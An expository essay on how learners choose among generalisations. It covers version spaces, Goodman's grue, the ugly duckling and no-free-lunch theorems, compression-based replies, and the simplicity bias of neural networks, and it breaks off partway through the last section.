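# How learners choose among generalisations, and why only some generalisations are useful

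## What does it mean to generalise, and what makes a generalisation useful?

Generalisation is the step from particular cases to a rule that also covers cases the learner has not met. Children generalise when they learn a word from a few uses, and a machine-learning system generalises when it sorts new photographs after training on old ones. Philosophers have worked on this step since the eighteenth century, when David Hume asked what justifies expecting unseen cases to resemble seen ones. Statisticians and computer scientists mostly ask a narrower question, which is how often the rule that a given procedure finds will be right about new cases.

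Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules disagree about cases outside the set. A learner that answers a new case has therefore chosen one of them, whether or not anyone intended it to. Learning theory, the philosophy of induction and cognitive science all study what drives that choice and when it turns out well. The question has also become a practical one since the spread of large neural networks.

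The word "generalisation" is used loosely. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) separates three senses: the process of building a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new data. The distinction matters because a sound process can produce a rule that someone then applies to cases it doesn't fit.

### Eight kinds of mushroom

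Suppose mushrooms differ in only three ways. The cap is red or brown, the smell is bitter or mild, and the size is large or small, which makes eight kinds. A learner has to sort them into poisonous and safe, and has met four kinds so far. Red bitter mushrooms of either size were poisonous. Brown mild ones of either size were safe, so the learner has not yet seen colour vary separately from smell.

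This is *learning from examples*, in which the learner receives cases with their right answers and returns a rule for answering further cases. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives an answer for every possible input, including those the learner has never seen. Here a hypothesis assigns one of two labels to each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. A *consistent hypothesis* gives the right answer on every training example. The learner has seen four kinds, which fixes their labels and leaves the other four free, so 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses are consistent.

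Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* inputs already seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions remain consistent with the data. On any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each answer. The 16 remaining mushroom hypotheses therefore split eight to eight on every unseen kind.

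Five of the 16 show how differently they treat the kinds that the learner has not met:

| Poisonous if the mushroom is… | Red, mild, large | Red, mild, small | Brown, bitter, large | Brown, bitter, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | poisonous | poisonous | safe | safe |
| bitter | safe | safe | poisonous | poisonous |
| red or bitter | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous |
| both red and bitter | safe | safe | safe | safe |
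| at least two of red, bitter and large | poisonous | safe | poisonous | safe |

"Red is poisonous" and "bitter is poisonous" are the two rules most people would think of, and they disagree on all four unseen kinds.

The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses that a learner can represent and that are consistent with its examples. Its size therefore depends on what the learner can represent. A learner that can express any labelling has 16 hypotheses in its version space. One that can only express rules about a single feature has two, the colour rule and the smell rule, and still has to choose between them.

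*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one consistent hypothesis to another. It can be a restriction, like the limit to single-feature rules, or a preference among the rules that remain, such as "try colour before smell". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the same distinction in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Their example is a shopper at a Groningen market who predicts from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Both features are continuous, so any region of the square they form is a possible rule, and infinitely many rules are consistent with the data.

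Two error rates measure how well a hypothesis does. *Training error* is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong, which for a hypothesis *h* and a sample *S* is

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|}.$$

*Test error* is the fraction of examples that *h* misclassifies among those the learner did not train on. It estimates what Sterkenburg and his co-authors call the true risk, the probability that *h* misclassifies a case drawn at random. The estimate depends on the assumption that training, test and future cases are all independent draws from one distribution. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a learner was trained on and the cases it is later given.

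All 16 mushroom hypotheses have a training error of zero. If the wood where the learner trained contains only the four familiar kinds, they also have a test error of zero on any new basket from that wood, however large. Their errors can differ only in a wood that contains other kinds.

### Generalising and generalising usefully

All 16 hypotheses generalise in the weak sense that each applies a rule to unseen cases. A *useful generalisation* is also right on the cases the learner will meet, and serves the purpose for which somebody wanted a rule.

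*A General Framework for Induction and a Study of Selective Induction* (Rendell, 1986) defines generalisation as sorting objects into classes, and induction as sorting them with a goal, which a utility function describes. In Rendell's account, there is no reason to prefer one sorting to another without a criterion. Even small problems have many possible classes. Twenty distinct objects can form more than a million. With six features of five values each, which is modest for a real problem, the number of possible classes has thousands of digits.

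Andreae had made the related argument, at an early conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), that generalisation is essential to any system that learns from examples but must be limited by constraints to be useful. The argument, which also appears in the book chapter *Constraint Limited Generalization* (Andreae, 1987), grew out of building NODDY, a system that acquired procedures from a teacher's examples. The thesis on NODDY, *Justified Generalization* (archived 2004), describes generalisation as an underconstrained task. The mushroom learner shows why a builder would think so. Without constraints, it has 16 rules that split evenly on every new kind of mushroom, so it can't help a forager with any mushroom the forager doesn't already know.

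A constraint can also stop a learner from finding the true hypothesis. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, call a restriction "correct" if the set of hypotheses it leaves still includes the true one. If mushrooms are poisonous when at least two of the three signs are present, a learner confined to single-feature rules cannot learn this from any examples. Andreae's argument establishes that some constraint is necessary, but which constraint helps depends on the mushrooms and on the person picking them.

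Suppose a forager is picking mushrooms in the new wood, where smell is the true sign of poison. The wood holds 100 mushrooms: 80 of the familiar kinds, ten red mild ones (safe) and ten brown bitter ones (deadly). The colour rule makes 20 mistakes. "Red or bitter" makes ten, all of them safe mushrooms thrown away. "Both red and bitter" also makes ten, all of them deadly mushrooms kept for eating. The last two rules have the same error rate, 10 per cent, but any forager would prefer "red or bitter" because its mistakes don't poison anyone.

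A chemist who collects poisonous mushrooms to extract the toxin would rank the same two rules in the opposite order. "Both red and bitter" would kill the forager because it misses some poisonous mushrooms, but it suits the chemist because it keeps the batch pure. "Red or bitter" would add ten harmless mushrooms to the batch. Someone sorting photographs can't use a rule about smell, however accurate it is. In a third wood, where colour and smell always agree, these differences don't matter and any of the 16 will do.

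Medicine has similar cases with higher stakes. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be sent home with antibiotics and high-risk patients admitted to hospital (Caruana, 2017). One method learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This pattern was real in the records because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, and because these patients tended to seek help sooner. The rule is sound for an administrator forecasting deaths under existing care, but dangerous for a doctor deciding whom to send home, because asthmatics sent home would lose the treatment that lowered their risk.

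Such a rule can go undetected in use because its predictions need not get worse, as Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with good prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. Because they die sooner, the model separates survivors from non-survivors even more sharply than before.

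They also prove, for a simple setting with one yes/no patient feature and one treatment, that a model whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed nothing. This is a strong reason to assess accuracy and usefulness separately. A rule usually has to be accurate on the relevant cases to be useful, and a pure forecast may need little else. Once people act on the rule, its usefulness also depends on the consequences of their actions.

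### Four decisions

"Choosing a generalisation" bundles together four decisions, and a learner can get any of them wrong while getting the others right.

The same examples can support different rules, so a learner needs some way to choose among them. Gordon and desJardins illustrate this with toy blocks. A learner sees that a small blue cube stays put on a table and that a small red sphere rolls off. If it prefers to describe things by size and colour, it concludes that small blue blocks are stable. If it uses only shape, it concludes that cubes are stable. These rules give different predictions for a small blue sphere. Shape is the better guide, but the two examples don't show this, and a reader who finds it obvious is relying on a lifetime of experience with balls.

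Current models leave the same kind of tie. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) illustrates this with ten equivalent models that assess an applicant, of which five predict "accept" and five "reject". Anyone who deploys only one of the ten won't see the disagreement, and the applicant's outcome will depend on which model they deployed.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that no single ranking of rules, such as simplest first, works everywhere. Its evidence is that the preferences of deep neural networks suit some kinds of data but appear not to suit others, such as tables. On this view, a preference for simplicity helps to the extent that it encodes real features of the domain. Separately, no argument could single out the right rule from the data alone.

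A forager with the right rule for one wood may apply it in another wood, in another country or to another family of fungi, and at some point it will fail. Ilievski and colleagues describe two ways of misjudging how far a rule applies. A model *undergeneralises* when a change that should make no difference, such as a shift in camera angle, changes its answer. It *overgeneralises* when it ignores a difference that matters and makes a confident false prediction, as when it infers something about a person from the statistics of a demographic group.

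The essay *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* ranks generalisations by how much they assume. Generalising from seen to unseen cases of the same sort assumes that the new cases come from the same source. Generalising from training data to a working application assumes more, because the application's data will rarely behave just like the training data. Drawing a conclusion about a whole population assumes still more. For example, the claim that a model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays better than radiologists do depends on whether the test images resemble those radiologists see in a year, in difficulty and in the proportion of healthy patients. A good test score supports the first kind of generalisation, but people often cite it as evidence for the third.

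**Whether to generalise at all.** Some facts are better memorised one by one. A learner can't work out the capital of France from the names of other capitals, so it has to memorise it. But memorised facts can go out of date, as when an election changes who holds an office. Ilievski and colleagues note that the task determines in advance whether a model is expected to generalise or memorise: recognising a new shape of vase requires a rule, while reasoning about legal precedents requires remembering the cases. The mushroom learner could likewise memorise the four kinds it knows and leave the rest unlabelled, which is close to declining to answer. A cautious forager does this and gathers fewer mushrooms as a result.

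The designer, an outer process that trains or selects the learner (such as evolution), or the learner itself may choose among generalisations. Gordon and desJardins describe this choice as a search on up to three levels. At the lowest level, the learner searches among hypotheses. The second level is a search among biases, such as different sets of features that the hypotheses may use. The top level governs how that second search proceeds. A designer may settle everything above the lowest level before learning starts, as in early machine-learning systems, whose bias stayed fixed. From about 1986, researchers became keenly interested in systems that shift their bias as they learn, which helps when the knowledge needed to choose a good bias is not available beforehand.

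The levels make it easier to see where people can add their knowledge. Gordon and desJardins imagine an expert who knows which 50 of 200 features are relevant but does not know the rule. If the system represents relevance explicitly, the expert only has to tag those 50 features. Otherwise, the expert must edit the program or mark an enormous number of individual hypotheses.

They also concede that a system which shifts its own bias is "itself just another bias", and they defend separating the levels mainly because it makes a system easier to build and repair. A learner's choice of bias therefore depends on another bias. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and argue that any learner that makes meaningful predictions starts with some bias that did not come from its data. For example, a learner that switches from judging mushrooms by colour to judging them by smell after one bad meal is following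 a rule for changing rules, which it had before the meal.

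## Can the data alone tell a learner which generalisation to choose?

A learner with no inductive bias must rely entirely on its examples. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that such a learner could repeat the answers in its examples but would have no grounds for answering any other question. The proof takes a few lines and uses no probability theory.

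### A tied vote

An unbiased learner can represent every labelling of the inputs and gives equal weight to all hypotheses consistent with its training examples. These hypotheses form its version space, and the learner labels a new input by taking a vote among them. For any input *x* outside the training examples and any hypothesis *h* in the version space, another hypothesis, *h′*, gives the opposite answer at *x* and agrees with *h* everywhere else. This *h′* is also in the version space, because the learner can represent every labelling and *h′* fits the training examples as well as *h* does. Flipping the answer at *x* turns *h′* back into *h*, so the version space divides into pairs with one vote for each answer, and the vote on *x* is tied.

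The 16 mushroom hypotheses form eight such pairs, so they split eight to eight on every unseen kind. More examples shrink the version space, but the remaining hypotheses still split evenly on each unseen kind. After the learner has seen seven of the eight kinds, two hypotheses remain, and they make opposite predictions about the eighth.

A bias can break the tie by excluding some of the twins or giving them less weight, and the answer then depends on which ones. Suppose two foragers have seen the same four kinds of mushroom, and each judges unseen kinds by the majority of the rules that fit those examples. The first considers only rules of the form "poisonous if it has all of these signs", where the possible signs are red, bitter and large. Three such rules fit, "red", "bitter" and "both red and bitter", and two of the three give "safe" for each of the four unseen kinds. The second forager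 considers only rules of the form "poisonous if it has at least one of these signs". Again three rules fit, "red", "bitter" and "red or bitter", but two of the three give "poisonous" for each unseen kind, so the foragers disagree about all four.

### Grue

A learner cannot choose a generalisation just by continuing the pattern in its examples, because the examples fit more than one pattern. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with a new colour word, "grue", defined using some future date, say the start of 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for any emerald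 first examined in 2030 or later. Like Mitchell's twin, the grue hypothesis matches the green hypothesis on everything in the sample and differs from it outside the sample.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words one starts from. He was answering the objection most people make to "grue", that it is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen". The two vocabularies translate into each other perfectly, so one can't tell by logic alone which is the natural one.

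Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, read Goodman's riddle as a problem of description, separate from Hume's problem of justification. Even if extending past patterns into the future were guaranteed to work, a learner would still not know which pattern to extend. The riddle also leaves the principle that nature is uniform with little content, because a world of grue emeralds is perfectly uniform in its grueness.

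Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to project from past cases to new ones. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman's rule favours the one with the better entrenched predicate. People have often projected "green" and almost never "grue", so the rule favours the hypothesis that emeralds are green.

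Goodman's rule describes scientific habit quite well and gives a definite answer. But entrenchment is a fact about speakers, so a community that had always projected "grue" could apply the rule just as faithfully and expect blue emeralds in 2030. The past success of "green" doesn't favour it over "grue", because up to now users of "grue" would have been right on exactly the same occasions. Entrenchment is an inductive bias that people inherit with their language, and Goodman's rule doesn't explain why predictions based on that bias should come true.

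### The ugly duckling

Another way to avoid choosing a rule is to judge a new case by its resemblance to old ones. For example, a learner could avoid a new mushroom if it looks more like the poisonous ones than the safe ones. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that resemblance needs a prior choice too. His result is called the *ugly duckling theorem* because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

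Let a property be any set of kinds. A kind has the property if it belongs to the set. With *n* kinds there are $2^n$ properties. Two different kinds share a property when both belong to the set, and each of the other $n-2$ kinds can be in or out, so any two kinds share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. Any two of the eight kinds of mushroom therefore share 64 of the 256 properties.

Most of those 256 properties are gerrymandered, of course, and a sensible forager would count only colour, smell and size. On that count a large red bitter mushroom shares two features with a small red bitter one and none with a small brown mild one. But suppose another forager describes mushrooms by three different yes/no features:

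- whether colour and smell "match" (red with bitter, or brown with mild)
- whether smell and size "match" (bitter with large, or mild with small)
- whether the mushroom is large

These features identify each of the eight kinds just as exactly, since size and the second feature determine the smell, and the smell and the first feature determine the colour. In this description, the large red bitter mushroom shares two features with the small brown mild one but only one with the small red bitter one, so the two foragers would sort the same mushrooms into different groups.

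Resemblance becomes informative once some properties are given more weight than others, and counting shared properties can't supply those weights. The *nearest-neighbour* method has the same requirement. It stores the training examples and gives a new case the majority label of the *k* closest ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it needs a measure of distance between inputs before it can run.

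### No free lunch

Mitchell's argument concerns a learner without a bias. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert found a similar tie among learners with every kind of bias when he averaged their performance over everything that might be true. Researchers now call his results the no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Cullen Schaffer had published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance".

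Let the *target function* *f* give the true label of every input. A learner receives a training set *d* of *m* examples and returns a hypothesis *h*. The theorem concerns the error of *h* on inputs outside the training set, which Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, writes as

$$C_{\text{OTS}}(f,h,d)=\frac{\sum_{q\notin d_X}\pi(q)\,L(f(q),h(q))}{\sum_{q\notin d_X}\pi(q)}.$$

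Here OTS stands for "off training set", $d_X$ is the set of inputs in the training set, and $\pi(q)$ is the weight of input *q*. *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The theorem is that

$$\sum_f P(C_{\text{OTS}}\mid f,m)$$

is the same for every learning algorithm. With two possible labels and a finite set *X* of inputs, the average error comes out at exactly one half:

$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}}\sum_f \mathbb{E}[\,C_{\text{OTS}}\mid f,m\,]=\frac{1}{2}.$$

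This follows from the twins. Once the training inputs and their labels are fixed, the learner gives some answer *h(q)* for each unseen input *q*. Each target function that fits the training labels has a twin that differs only at *q*, so exactly half of these functions agree with *h(q)*, and the average error at *q* is one half. The same is true at every unseen input, so any weighted average of the errors over unseen inputs is also one half. Since this holds for every training set, it also holds for the average over training sets.

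In the mushroom example, all learners have the same distribution of errors as well as the same average. After seeing the four known kinds, a learner labels the four unknown ones. Of the 16 possible sets of true labels, one matches the learner's labels completely, four differ from them on one kind, six on two, four on three, and one on all four. These counts are the same for a careful learner and for one that tosses a coin once for each kind and keeps the result.

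Predicting a sequence gives the same result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning, from the record of earlier days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one. Across all eight histories, a rule that predicts more of the same therefore does no better than a rule that always predicts a change.

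The theorem rests on two conditions: every target function carries equal weight in the average, and only unseen inputs count towards the error. If seen inputs count as well, the tie disappears. Over all eight kinds of mushroom equally weighted, a learner that keeps its four training labels and guesses the rest has an average error of a quarter. One that perversely reverses its training labels has an average error of three quarters. (The method of scoring matters too, since the theorem need not hold for other loss functions.)

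In large problems, though, a learner sees so few of the possible inputs that counting the seen ones hardly changes its expected error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound for inputs made of 40 yes/no features, with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million examples, the expected error on unseen inputs differs from the expected error on all inputs by less than about one in a million. The uniform average over targets is therefore the condition that matters most.

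### What the uniform average can support

Wolpert's favourite illustration concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose among learning algorithms. The user holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-back part. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) points out that both procedures are themselves learning algorithms, so the theorem applies to them. If wins are weighted by their size, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses. Wolpert concedes that targets on which anti-cross-validation wins are difficult to produce, and that no scientist would use the method. But he complains that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that makes everyone so sure cross-validation is better.

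Critics immediately replied that the uniform average assumes its conclusion. If all labellings are equally likely, an unseen case has an even chance of either label however many examples the learner has studied, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues wrote in 1995 that such a distribution defines a universe in which learning is impossible.

Wolpert replies that he never claimed that real targets are uniformly distributed. He uses the uniform average to compare algorithms, and they also tie when one averages over all the probability distributions that might govern the targets, instead of over the targets themselves. A defender of some algorithm therefore has to say how real problems depart from uniformity, not just that they do, because a different departure would favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average is also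 uniform and needs just as much defence. They would put the burden of proof on Wolpert.

Both sides seem partly right. The theorem is indisputable as a statement about counts, and Wolpert is correct that "the world is regular" doesn't select an algorithm. But the step from "as many targets" to "no reason to prefer" assumes that the targets are equally probable, and nothing in the mathematics supports that assumption.

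A weaker result, which needs no averaging, is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a target on which it does badly and another learner does well. One can prove this by choosing a target that contradicts the learner's answers on the unseen inputs, and a rival learner that always outputs that target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the real lesson to be that no learning algorithm is universal, since each one fails in some situations that another could have handled. Data alone therefore can't tell a learner which generalisation to choose, but it doesn't follow that all choices are equally good.

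### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald build a reply on this, starting from how people use learning algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems treat an algorithm as a function from data to a hypothesis, but many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a *model*, meaning the set of hypotheses to consider or a probability distribution over them. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether such an algorithm works in general. We should instead require it to do about as well as its model allows.

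Some algorithms provably meet that demand. *Empirical risk minimisation* picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Suppose the model $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and the *n* training examples and all future cases are independent draws from one distribution. Then the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best hypothesis in $\mathcal{F}$ by at most

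$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

A forager who considers six rules (each of the three signs, and the opposite of each) and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on 1,000 training mushrooms will, on average, come within three percentage points of the best rule. Picking the rule with the most mistakes comes equally close to the worst. A similar bound holds for cross-validation, which approaches the best of the candidate algorithms, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. Given the model, this is a clear reason to prefer the ordinary procedures.

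Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why this is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, despite appearing to contradict it. Under the uniform average, the best and worst hypotheses in a model of moderate size both have an error close to one half. Choosing the best one is still the right policy, but it barely reduces the error.

The bound depends on the size of the model. If the model contains every labelling of the inputs, as it does for Mitchell's unbiased learner, $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ equals $|X|\ln 2$. The bound then drops below one half only once there are about 1.4 times as many examples as possible inputs. With 40 yes/no features, that is about 1.5 trillion examples. A learner that rules out no labelling therefore gets no useful guarantee until it has had the chance to see most of the possible inputs.

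Sterkenburg and Grünwald openly acknowledge that the model remains unjustified. A forager who supplies only rules about colour will get the best rule about colour, which may be a poor one. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims: that every induction needs some assumption, and that every induction needs the same assumption, such as the uniformity of nature. The first does not imply the second. A toxicologist can defend a local assumption about a family of fungi without defending the uniformity of nature, which is much closer to how researchers argue in practice. But the local assumption still needs justification, because it rests on earlier inductions with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this chain leads back to the original problem of induction.

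The guarantee also depends on the training and future cases coming from the same source. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, object that this is often unrealistic, so the reply only moves the problem of justification back a step. In medicine, every clinic, laboratory and measuring device biases the data in its own way, and accuracy drops when a system is used on data from elsewhere. They would rather assess a learner by an explanation of its output that experimenters can test, for instance by checking whether the image regions a network relied on contain tumour tissue. They admit that this moves the problem again, to finding such an explanation.

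Deep learning fits this scheme badly, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. The formal model behind a large neural network contains almost every continuous function, which is too many to express an assumption about the problem. The bias that makes the network succeed must therefore lie partly in the training procedure, which steers the network towards a small subset of those functions. The user has not deliberately supplied this bias, so a justification relative to the user's model has little basis.

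### One bias for many domains

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, go after the uniform average itself. They argue that real data differ from uniformly random data in a particular and measurable way. The measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*: the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of tosses itself. For a uniformly random string of *n* bits,

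$$P(K(x)\le n-k)\le 2^{1-k},$$

so at most one string in 512 can lose even ten bits. A uniform average over targets is in effect an average over incompressible ones.

A classifier that predicts labels well also compresses them. Anyone who has the inputs and the classifier needs only a few extra bits to recover the right labels, mainly to correct its mistakes. Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. For *n* uniformly random labels from *C* classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier *p* satisfies

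$$\text{CE}(p)\ge \ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\bigl(K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+\log(1/\delta)+c\bigr).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the classifier's probabilities fit the labels, and $\ln C$ is its value for blind guessing. The constant *c* depends on the programming language. With a million random yes/no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can improve on guessing by only about one per cent. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one limits how well a short classifier can fit its own training data.

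Real labels, unlike uniformly random ones, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks on a range of tables and two standard collections of photographs, then added up the bits needed for the network, the code and the remaining errors. For most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, and the labels for the photographs also compressed well. These results rule out, with extremely high confidence, anything like a uniform distribution as the source of those labels.

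They then tested whether one bias could serve unrelated domains. They converted tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, turning each column into a pixel, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks suit photographs because they detect local patterns that can appear anywhere in the picture. The tables had no such spatial structure, but the networks still did well. A guarantee based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance. They also report that language models, even untrained ones, favour simple sequences.

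Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can replace much of the hand-picking of algorithms. In one demonstration, they combined a small image network, which does better on small datasets, with a large one, which does better on big datasets. They added a penalty that favoured the small network unless the large one was needed to fit the data, and the combination matched the better network in both settings. They also calculate that if a user chose among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, the validation and test errors would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with 99 per cent probability.

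This is good evidence that the uniform average is a poor guide to the datasets people work with, but weaker evidence that one bias is enough. The experiment with tables shows that an ill-suited network can do much better than chance, not that it can match a method designed for tables. People also tend to assemble datasets where they expect the inputs to predict the labels, so the sample probably leans towards learnable problems. And low complexity doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn a problem easily. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well, because they do a bounded amount of computation on each input.

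Wolpert had already objected to a similar, earlier argument that used algorithmic information theory against the no-free-lunch theorems. He said that it merely assumes a distribution that favours short programs and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which the theorems allow. Goldblum and colleagues go beyond assumption because they measured real datasets. But inferring that the next dataset will also be compressible is itself an induction, so Hume's question applies to it as well.

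Simplicity also depends on the language in which one measures it. In 1990 Wolpert, in *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization*, had already observed that nobody knew a model-independent way to pick the most reasonable measure of information. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound in which a hypothesis of *K* bits has a true error at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

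above its training error, with probability $1-\delta$. Take 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence. A rule that needs 100 bits gets a margin of about six percentage points. If another language needs 1,000 bits for the same rule, the margin is about 19 points. The lengths in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, so the choice matters less and less as data accumulate. With few examples it can decide which rule counts as the simplest, and a speaker of Goodman's "grue" language would rank the hypotheses about emeralds accordingly.

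Simplicity doesn't fully settle the forager's choice, even if the forager is content to measure it by the length of a rule in ordinary English. It gives a reason to drop "at least two of red, bitter and large". But "red" and "bitter" are equally simple, at one word each, and they disagree about every kind of mushroom the forager has not yet seen.

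## Which generalisations do neural networks prefer, and why do they often work?

A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between the units are numbers called *weights*, and each setting of the weights gives one hypothesis. Training usually starts from random weights and uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. A large network often has far more weights than training examples, in which case many different settings fit the examples perfectly.

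### Fitting noise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how little the training examples constrain such a network. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. Ordinary image networks still reached almost zero training error, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the photographs. The networks' test error was high. When trained with the true labels, the same networks had low error on both the training and test photographs.

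This is a puzzle for classical learning theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. The theory attributes good generalisation to low *capacity*, meaning roughly that the learner can't fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low, training error is probably close to true error for every hypothesis the learner could return. Training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent, but that doesn't make the network's capacity low in practice, because a learner confined to a small set of hypotheses would have failed to fit the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks trained on the true labels did only slightly worse without the usual devices for discouraging complicated solutions, such as penalties on large weights.

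A sharper theorem of the same kind would not help. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are noise that no hypothesis can predict. A network that fits its training labels perfectly has zero training error but a true error of at least 10 per cent, so the gap between the two remains at least 10 percentage points however many examples the network gets.

The networks can represent hypotheses that fit the training data but fail on new cases, so something must steer training away from them when the labels are real. The statistician Leo Breiman had already asked in 1995 why networks with so many weights don't *overfit*, meaning fit chance patterns in the training set and so predict new cases less well.

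### What a network computes before training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a problem small enough to count the possible functions. It resembles the mushroom problem, but with seven yes/no features instead of three. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions that assign a yes or no to each. The network trains on 64 inputs and then predicts the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

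They first looked at networks that had not been trained at all. The *prior over functions*, $P(f)$, is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function *f*:

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\Theta)=f]\;P_{\text{par}}(\Theta)\,d\Theta.$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $P_{\text{par}}$ for the distribution they are drawn from, and $\mathcal{N}(\Theta)$ for the function the network computes with them. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that function is *f* and 0 otherwise. Mingard and colleagues estimated the prior from 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network.

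To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its answers to the 128 inputs, in a fixed order, as a string of zeros and ones and checked how far a standard compression method could shorten it. A function that always answers "no" gives 128 zeros and has very low complexity. Most functions give strings with no pattern.

The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where *K* is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halved it. The number of functions grows at the opposite rate, because there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity *K*. The total probability of all functions at a given complexity is therefore roughly

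$$2^K\times 2^{-K}=1,$$

up to a constant that is the same for every *K*. A random network is about as likely to compute some simple function as some complex one, even though the complex ones vastly outnumber the simple ones.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the true function has a complexity of 20 bits, which gives it a prior probability of around $2^{-20}$. A typical complex function is unrelated to the true one and matches 64 given labels only by luck, with probability $2^{-64}$. So even if complex functions hold most of the prior probability, the ones that fit the training examples hold at most about $2^{-64}$ of it in total. This is far less than the true function's share, so the main alternatives to the true function are other simple functions.

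A small change in the exponent would break this cancellation. If $P(f)$ fell as $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, the total probability at complexity *K* would grow as $2^{0.1K}$. All the functions of 100 bits together would then be 256 times as likely as all those of 20 bits.

### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies had found a similar bias towards simple functions but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by using units that apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, and drawing the initial weights from a bell curve whose width they could set. Raising the width from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions.

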